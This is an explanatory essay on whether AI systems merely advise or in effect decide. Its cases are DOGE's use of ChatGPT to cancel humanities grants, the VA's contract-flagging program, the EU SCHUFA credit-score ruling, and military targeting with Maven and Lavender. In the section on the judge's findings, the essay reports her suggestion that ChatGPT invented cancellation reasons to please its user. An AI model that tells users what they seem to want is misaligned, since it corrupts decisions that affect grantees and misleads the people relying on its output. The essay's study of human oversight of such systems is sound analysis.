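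A third project was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", summarised the project in a sentence and added the tag "#DEI", without saying how the project was connected to DEI. The format made this easy, because ChatGPT had to give its verdict first and then had only about twenty words to justify it.

The president's test was narrower than Fox's. He had told agencies to identify grantees funded to "provide or advance" DEI programmes, services or activities, a description that does not fit an archive of concert tapes.

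Another problem was that Fox asked the question about grants in which NEH's staff had found no DEI. When real DEI projects are rare, a larger share of the "Yes" answers to a loose question will be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff had overlooked 50 real DEI projects among 1,000 they rated "not applicable". A question loose enough to get a "Yes" for all 50, and for 40% of the other 950, would flag 430 grants. Of those, 380 would be wrong, or nearly nine in ten.

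The faulty instructions may have done what Fox wanted, though they would normally count as a coding error. He testified that he was looking for more grants to terminate, and a question that almost any grant could fail worked well for that purpose.

Asking ChatGPT a better question might not have saved many grants, either. McMahon counted 1,057 that the officials ended on the DEI label alone, which leaves about 400 others on the cancellation lists. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they also wanted to cancel grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities, and McDonald spoke of starting with "a clean slate". A "No" from ChatGPT therefore seems to have given a grant little protection. Much of what ChatGPT contributed was a written reason for each cancellation, which made a sweeping decision look like many individual ones.

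### The chairman's objection

On 1 April McDonald emailed Fox about the spreadsheet. He said that where the stated reason showed no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling the grant and Fox should let the funding continue. He conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation.

They had been pressing him for some time. The day before, Fox had told McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top" and that he should let them know if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure, and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

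Fox sent the letters himself from an email account outside NEH, most of them on 2 April. McDonald testified that he had not typed the signature on them and that DOGE's people presumably had. Some of NEH's senior staff learned of the cancellations only afterwards. The agency's chief information officer apologised to one group of grantees and told them staff like himself "didn't realize it was happening".

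When lawyers questioned McDonald in January 2026, he said he had not known ChatGPT was used and did not think AI was an appropriate way to pick grants for termination. They showed him some of its reasons, and he disagreed with several. One grant was to digitise flap books, old volumes with moving paper parts, so that the flaps still worked. ChatGPT had described this as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said mischaracterised the grant.

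He also testified that he "was the final decider", which was the government's position throughout. That position has some support, since he allowed the officials to use his name and may have had some influence over which few grants survived. ACLS attributes one list of recommended "grants to keep" to him and Wolfson. McMahon did not believe he was the decider. He could not explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not, and his email said that the decision belonged to someone else. In her view, his signature was "a fig leaf" and his authority was only formal.

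As a human reviewer should, McDonald noticed that the reasons were bad, without being told where they came from, and he said so before most of the letters went out. Automation bias therefore does not explain this outcome. His objection failed because the officials could go ahead without his agreement. An organisation chart would have shown a human in the loop, but having a reviewer does not make a system advisory if his refusal has no effect on the decision.

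Fox and Cavanaugh were the people who could have rejected ChatGPT's answers. For them it was an advisory system, since nothing happened until they acted. Yet neither Fox nor the government could name one case in which he had read a reason, disagreed with it and spared the grant. A high approval rate alone would not show that he wasn't checking, but anyone who checked these answers, which included the ones about the plastics history and the concert tapes, would have rejected some.

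### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon found for the grantees on three grounds. The first was free speech, which the First Amendment protects. The government may choose its own message and need not pay for others', but NEH's grants support what private scholars and institutions want to say. Officials may not withdraw that support because they dislike the viewpoint. She called the cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination".

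She also found a breach of the equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment, which limits the federal government's power to treat people differently. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she reasoned that the officials had used explicit classifications by race, sex, religion, ethnicity, national origin and other characteristics without a rational connection to any legitimate government interest.

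Finally, DOGE had acted without statutory authority, or *ultra vires*. Congress gave the power to fund humanities projects to NEH's chairperson and gave DOGE no power over them. The president had ordered DOGE only to advise, and an executive order cannot create authority that Congress has withheld. The government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory", in a dispute over its records, but McMahon held that its role at NEH had not been advisory.

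The ruling on authority depended on who made the decision, whereas the two constitutional rulings depended on how the officials chose which grants to cancel. The constitutional rulings would therefore apply even if McDonald had picked every grant himself. They would also apply if ChatGPT had made no mistakes, because more accurate software would still have carried out the same unlawful policy. Fox defended ChatGPT's "Yes" for a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust, saying that the film amplified "marginalized" female voices. McMahon treated that case as a clear violation because the officials had cancelled the grant for its perspective.

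The judge did not rule on whether the process was too careless. The plaintiffs had argued that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear that claim. The case is therefore a poor precedent for arguing that officials may not use a chatbot to sort grants.

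### What the judge blamed on the officials and on the tool

The government argued that the case was really about unpaid contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles money claims against the United States. It also argued that the cancellations were a lawful way to carry out the president's policies and reduce spending. Finally, it suggested that if grants had been classified by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it, and that Fox had used ChatGPT only to draw out context and inform the reasons for cancelling.

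McMahon rejected the last of these arguments. Fox had chosen the tool, written the question and set the criterion, and DOGE had adopted the answers wholesale. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and saw no distinction between it and the government for constitutional purposes. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files invented case citations and then blames the AI that wrote them.

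Her criticism of ChatGPT itself was narrower. She found many of its reasons incoherent, and suggested that it might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them to please him. ChatGPT would then have been pursuing an unintended objective, satisfying its user instead of classifying grants. This is possible, since chatbots tend to tell people what they seem to want to hear, but the explanation works best if Fox entered the descriptions in one long conversation, where earlier requests could influence later answers. The loose wording of the question explains the same results on its own, and nobody seems to have tested the two explanations against each other, for instance by rerunning the descriptions with a stricter question.

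The president had allowed only 30 days, which is the best practical argument for using ChatGPT, but people could still have read the applications in that time. At half an hour each, 1,162 applications would take 581 hours, or less than two weeks for eight people. ChatGPT could also have made a first pass, and people could then have read the applications it flagged. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE's general approach was to move quickly so that government employees could not drag their feet.

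### The appeal

The government appealed on 6 July 2026. The appeal was still pending in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and had not changed the result. McMahon's permanent injunction requires the government to rescind the cancellations and forbids it to give the money to anyone else. In August she also ordered that 2.5% of the money be held back for possible lawyers' fees.

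The government's best hope may be its argument about contracts, because the Supreme Court accepted versions of it in two emergency orders in 2025. Its prospects on free speech look worse. The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear a separate case about grants to University of California researchers, including some from NEH. That left in place another appeals court's ruling that ending grants as DEI-related probably violated the First Amendment. McMahon had relied on that ruling, but it does not bind the court that will hear this appeal. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case also does not mean that it agrees with the ruling.

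### The "munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

DOGE used a similar method at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica described a program that labelled VA contracts "MUNCHABLE" if they looked safe to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, finished the first version on his second day in the job.

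He had a stronger case for automation than Fox did, because the VA had about 76,000 contracts to review. At half an hour each, the review would take 38,000 hours, or more than 200 people working full-time for a month, so some kind of automatic first sort was hard to avoid.

In a separate analysis of the code, ProPublica found that the program gave the AI model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. The program recorded about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. Adding up those values could have revealed the error, since they come to more than $37 billion. The correct values were available in public databases.

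Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but didn't tell it what a hospital needs to provide that care. The model marked internet service as munchable because it was several steps removed from patients. It also marked a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, after failing to extract any information about the contract and assuming the work was administrative. As at NEH, the prompt mentioned DEI without defining it. ProPublica also found that when the instructions were amended to correct past errors, the changes always addressed contracts the model had failed to flag, and nobody seems to have tried as hard to correct it for flagging too many.

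Lavingia said that he gave his list to VA employees, that they corrected the wrong values, and that no contract was terminated "without human review". The VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. The numbers are some evidence that this review mattered. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, while the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 in total. Most of the flagged contracts were therefore still in place at that point, whereas almost no grants survived at NEH.

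But the review was still going on when those figures came out, and ProPublica found that the VA had already cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments. VA employees said they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, some employees got only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters.

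Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the VA's reviewers had the power to refuse, and an agency's own account may not be enough to show it. In the NEH case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. Evidence of how Fox had used it appeared only after McMahon ordered the government to hand over more.

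## The European ruling on credit scores: when advice counts as a decision

In the NEH case, McMahon had to decide whether DOGE had only advised. The EU's highest court faced a similar question in 2023 about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores and leaves lending decisions to banks. The court held that calculating a score can itself count as a decision, even though the bank has the final say. Whether it does depends on how closely the bank follows the score, and courts are still working out how to prove that.

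### Article 22 and its apparent loophole

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court treats Article 22 as a ban, so companies must obey it even if nobody claims the right or complains.

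A company may still let a computer decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Under Article 15 she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

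Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could seemingly avoid it by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. One test is whether the human's part was meaningful. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reads Article 22 this way and links it to an €825 million fine against Uber.

Companies could also avoid the ban by dividing the work. A credit agency calculates a score by computer but does not itself refuse the loan. The bank refuses it after one of its employees has looked at the file. On a narrow reading, Article 22 applies to neither company, even though the score may have determined the outcome.

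### OQ's refused loan

SCHUFA predicts whether someone will repay a loan by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and looking at how those people behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions about contracts themselves.

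After the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges doubted SCHUFA's position, because the score normally determined whether a bank would lend. They also saw that OQ might never get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one if it had made no decision, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the score was already a decision. SCHUFA argued that the court should not answer, partly because the company had since deleted the score.

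The court ruled on 7 December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges applied all three conditions to the score instead of the bank's refusal, and that choice largely determined the result.

The judges found that the regulation does not define "decision" and that the term is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. It did not matter whether a bank employee later looked at the file, because the score already existed by then. To assess the score's effects, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

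The court also relied on the purpose of the law. If the score counted only as a preparatory step, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the scoring and the final decision between them, and people like OQ would lose their right to an explanation. The court therefore held that the automated production of a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

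In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked for real authority and gave little weight to who held formal authority. One can reasonably object that a score alone does not determine whether someone is refused credit, and that SCHUFA cannot make a bank follow it. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a German forum for constitutional lawyers, found it "less clear" that a score is a decision, and noted that the conclusion rested on the Wiesbaden court's finding of fact. The same score, calculated in the same way, can therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank and only advice when it sends it to another. This is awkward for SCHUFA, which may not know how each client uses its scores. But an adviser's real authority always depends on how the recipient behaves, so a law based on real authority can hardly avoid this problem.

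Credit scoring remained legal after the ruling, but SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions, and the court left it to the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law provided one. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but did not cover producing them. A new German provision on scoring applies from 20 November 2026.

### What "draws strongly" leaves open

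The judgment sets no threshold. Suppose three lenders each receive 1,000 applications, and SCHUFA gives 200 of the applicants a low score. (All the numbers here are invented.)

| Lender | Refuses with a low score | Refuses with a good score | Share of all refusals with a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 of 200 (95%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 83% |
| B | 100 of 200 (50%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 71% |
| C | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 20% |

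Lender A's situation is close to the case the court decided. The lender refuses 95% of people with low scores, which is "almost all", so SCHUFA has probably made an automated decision about them.

Lender B follows a low score only half the time, so SCHUFA could say that the bank uses its own judgement. An applicant could reply that a low score raises her chance of refusal from 5% to 50%. If people with low scores were otherwise like everyone else, Lender B would have refused only about 10 of the 200 applicants with low scores without seeing the score, so the score accounts for about 90 of its 100 refusals. (The true number would be lower, because people with low scores probably also have lower incomes and more debt.) The score can therefore decide most of these refusals, even though the bank disregards half of the low scores. The judgment does not settle whether the lender's general practice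 or the individual refusal matters.

Lender C also refuses half the people with low scores, but it refuses half of everyone else. The score has no visible influence on its decisions, so a court can learn very little from the 50% figure alone.

Even 95% is not conclusive, because Lender A might have refused the same people after looking at their income and debts. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the risk score's recommendation in about 70% of the hearings where the judge had not seen it. Agreement between a decision-maker and an adviser can mean that both rely on the same facts. To show that a bank *draws on* the score, a rejected applicant would need to know what the bank would have done without the score, and the applicant has no way to find out.

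### Later judgments

The European court ruled on credit scores again in February 2025, in a case about a phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, the court reaffirmed that calculating the score was automated decision-making, even though the phone company might seem to be the one deciding. It also held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. An agency that claims trade secrecy has to show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

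National courts have mostly dealt with the problem of proof. In Germany, the regional court in Bayreuth held in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that if a business pays for a credit agency's scores, courts should presume that the score strongly influenced its decision unless someone shows otherwise. Businesses rarely pay for information they ignore, although they may buy a score as one input among several. Other German judges were less receptive, and Janal (2026) complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that the civil courts had mostly carried on as before.

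Germany's Federal Court of Justice then ruled in four SCHUFA cases on 21 October 2026. If an applicant shows that a company received her score and turned her down soon afterwards, the courts will now presume that the score was decisive. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) likens the score to lightning and the refusal to thunder. The presumption makes the case of Lender B easier, since an applicant it refused no longer needs to know how the lender treats everyone else. SCHUFA might still be able to rebut the presumption with evidence about how the lender reached its decision.

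SCHUFA nevertheless won its appeals, because the lower court in Dresden had ordered it to disclose more without properly establishing which scores had been decisive. That court must now examine the scores one by one. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, and cannot refuse just by calling the method a secret.

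Hubrig objects that people must wait for a refusal before they can learn how the scoring works. This is a real drawback, because a mistake is easier to correct before it has lost someone a flat or a loan. But only people who have been subject to an automated decision have the right to an explanation, and under the 2023 ruling a score that influences nobody isn't an automated decision. People can still ask for a copy of their data at any time, which often lets them find a wrong entry.

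The third condition is also unsettled. An Austrian consumer association sued an online shop that automatically withholds payment options such as "buy now, pay later" from customers with poor credit ratings. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that the Austrian judges referred the case to the European court. These customers can presumably still buy the goods by paying at once, so the case may show how serious a consequence has to be to meet the condition.

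### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies may generally make significant decisions by computer alone. They must tell the person about the decision and let her respond to it, contest it and get a human to step in. A ban similar to the old one still applies to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity.

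The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, so a clerk who simply follows a score may not be meaningfully involved. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act does not address whether a supplier's score can itself be a decision, and the SCHUFA ruling came too late to bind British courts.

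The European Commission has also proposed loosening the rules, though less sharply. Its draft would let companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that disagreement among member states had delayed a vote on the package.

### Requiring an overseer

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires companies to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and the requirement applies whether the system advises or decides.

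As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. McDonald had the competence to see that ChatGPT's reasons for cancelling grants were bad, but not the authority to stop the cancellations.

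An overseer who watches a running system and can stop it may satisfy Article 14 of the Act, so a system that makes decisions can generally comply without a person approving each one. The main exception covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

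The rules for high-risk systems do not bind lenders yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amending regulation to 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

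### Whether overseers can do the job

The researcher Ben Green challenged the whole approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on humans in three ways: some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could override the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argued that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot.

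He also argued that these policies can do harm. A legislature might reject a flawed algorithm used without oversight, but accept it if a human is supposed to check it. The agency and the vendor can then blame the human when something goes wrong. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead.

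Much of the later evidence supports him. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI critically and still followed errors planted in its output, so Article 14's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias may achieve little. Once a system makes few errors, reviewing every case can introduce more errors than it corrects, even when the reviewers are fairly careful.

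The best reply to Green is that an overseer can add a great deal when she has information the system lacks. A bank employee who sees only the credit agency's data has little basis for disagreeing with the score. But if the applicant calls to say that the unpaid debt belongs to someone else with the same name, the employee can check and correct the record, even if she is poor at judging statistical predictions. Article 22 already provides for this by giving people the right to state their case and have a human intervene. The Dane County case is consistent with this, since the judge there held a live hearing and seems to have done better than the score.

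This reply is a stronger argument for a right to be heard than for routine approval. It also does little about errors that no applicant can see, such as a formula that slightly underrates everyone in one neighbourhood. Green seems right to demand evidence in those cases. The AI Act partly meets that demand by requiring lenders to describe their oversight arrangements before they start using a high-risk system, but it doesn't require them to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

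## Military targeting: the Maven system and the Minab school strike

The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems. The US armed forces have their own rule that people must vet and approve every target, whether or not software proposed it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of a US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 100 children. Within a week, the US military had evidence that the missile was its own.

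The campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, an AI-based planning program. Nobody has established that Maven or any other AI helped cause the mistake, and officials blame people and old data. But people familiar with the case say commanders skipped checks to have targets ready quickly, and software that speeds up planning can add to the pressure to work fast.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with drone footage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that some analysts spent sixteen-hour days watching video for small anomalies. Maven's software picked out objects for the analysts to look at.

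Palantir, an American data company, has since turned Maven into a general tool for planning attacks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can suggest targets, rank them by importance, identify the unit best placed to strike and propose a weapon and a line of attack. An officer selects from these options by clicking on a screen. After the strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

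Anthropic's model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, and accounts of its role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Maven can suggest targets without Claude, so some of the disagreement may come from treating the two as one system.

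Maven is an advisory system because a person must order each strike. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), legal advisers review each proposed target, and a three-star commander usually approves it, or someone higher if the target is sensitive. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs the war as head of US Central Command (Centcom), said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

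*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley said Maven and a related data platform had helped "compress targeting timelines from days into seconds", but did not specify which step now takes seconds. In the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours.

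These figures don't measure how long anyone spent checking a target. Planners had chosen many of the first day's targets well in advance, so the thousand strikes that day may not all have been approved that day.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to the New York Times, it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers disappeared, and the site gained three entrances for the public, markings for a sports field and blue and pink walls. By 2026 the school had its own website.

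The US military keeps a central database of potential targets. Each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. The Washington Post reported that for the school's entry, this was probably either Centcom's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

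An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited by The Decoder. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. When the war began, the DIA's data still labelled it a military target, and officers at Centcom used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

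When information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is old, intelligence officers are expected to check it against recent satellite images from another agency before using it. Just Security, a forum on law and national security, notes that the officers reportedly did not verify that the data was current. The building's new use was visible even in publicly available images.

Military databases also contained alerts that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The alerts appeared inside the platform that the Pentagon uses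 to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, the failure was the opposite of automation bias, since the software gave correct advice and the people in charge overrode it.

Several important facts are still missing from the public record:

- Nobody has named the person who approved the building as a target.
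- It is unclear what the planners thought it was. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the military had identified it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.
- The building may have been on the list for years, or it may have been among hundreds of locations that the military added in the last weeks before the war.
- Maven issued coordinates and priorities for targets in the campaign, but no published evidence shows whether it did so for the school.
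- US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but may not have taken this step.

Even the number of dead is uncertain. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, while O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children.

### Old data or too little time

On one reading, AI had nothing to do with the strike. Military investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the error, and officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The reason, according to the sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), is that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas a naval base is a fixed site that would already have been on Centcom's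 list. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post much the same.

The same kind of mistake happened long before Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA relied on outdated maps and gave the US military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. The air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

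AI might have prevented the Minab strike. A simple internet search could have found the school, and Albergotti notes that it appeared in Iranian business listings. Software could compare every entry in the target database with public maps and send the mismatches to an analyst. Centcom seems to have drawn this lesson. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence.

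The other reading is that software made it much faster to propose and plan strikes but did not speed up checking as much, so commanders no longer had time to use the formal authority they still held. This reading does not depend on Maven having chosen the school. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to confirm that targets are legitimate. Three people who know the vetting process told the Washington Post that, given the speed and scale of the campaign, older targets may not have received updated vetting.

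The military probably could have checked the first day's fixed targets, at least those chosen in advance, if its commanders had started sooner or been willing to wait a little. If an analyst needs two hours (a guess) to compare one entry with recent images and search for the site online, checking 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 people. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the satellite imagery agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands.

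The reported rush for targets is the best evidence that haste contributed to the strike. It doesn't show that Maven caused the haste, because commanders have always wanted to hit as much as possible on the first day of a war. Determining whether AI made a difference would require knowing how many targets Centcom would have attacked that day without it. The officials who clear AI of blame have mostly spoken anonymously, and the Pentagon has a large stake in Maven's reputation because it is making the system a permanent program for the whole department. According to O'Connor, some later press reports list over-reliance on AI among the causes, so the first reading isn't settled either.

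There is little evidence that AI has made targeting safer overall. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after the US introduced AI, and Shabibi found no sign that AI had reduced it. The increase could have other causes, such as a larger number of strikes, so it is only weak evidence that AI does harm, but it is a reason not to assume that AI protects civilians.

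### The unreleased findings

The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two establish what a weapon hit and how much damage it did. For the Minab strike, both were complete within a week and pointed to US responsibility. In the third stage, analysts review all the available intelligence. Centcom's leaders had not ordered that stage by early July, and CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation by a general from outside Centcom was meant to replace it.

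That general submitted his findings to Centcom in April. The same official said the further delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. President Trump said in July that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November.

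The delay matters for future strikes as well as for accountability. CNN's sources said Centcom had shared what it learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that who makes the decision matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

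More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. They have had no public answer. In July about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the investigation's findings and an unclassified account of what went wrong. Congress also seems to know little about military AI in general, as the headline of NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* suggests. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

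### Lavender

In Minab, the wrong information came from a database that people maintained, but reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe a system that produced the errors itself. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a program called Lavender that scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

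The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system about 90% accurate and then let them use its lists without examining why it had picked someone. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 errors, and checking that each person was male would catch only the women among them.

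The Israeli army denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot verify either version. The officers' testimony is detailed and comes from several people, but it is anonymous and mostly concerns the early part of the war. If it is accurate, Lavender came close to deciding who was targeted, even though its formal role was to advise.

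### The American rule on human judgment

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The definition covers weapons that nobody supervises as well as those with a human "on the loop", meaning a person who supervises the weapon and can stop it.

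The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon rather than each individual target. A commander might therefore satisfy the rule by sending an autonomous drone into an area where she has good reason to expect only enemy tanks. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an emergency.

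The rule would not have protected the children in Minab, because a Tomahawk missile flying to coordinates that officers have set does not choose its own target, and Maven is planning software, not a weapon. Task & Purpose quotes David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, as saying that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. The directive makes the same distinction, so it places few demands on software that supports the people who decide.

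It is also only a policy, which the Pentagon can change. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, has urged Congress to write human control over lethal decisions into law, and quotes Vice President Vance in support of the principle. The group's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) acknowledges a serious case for military autonomy. Software can process information faster than any human team, and a force that decides faster than its enemy has an advantage. Waiting for approval can also lead to deaths, for example when a ship has seconds to shoot down an incoming missile.

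### Anthropic and the Pentagon

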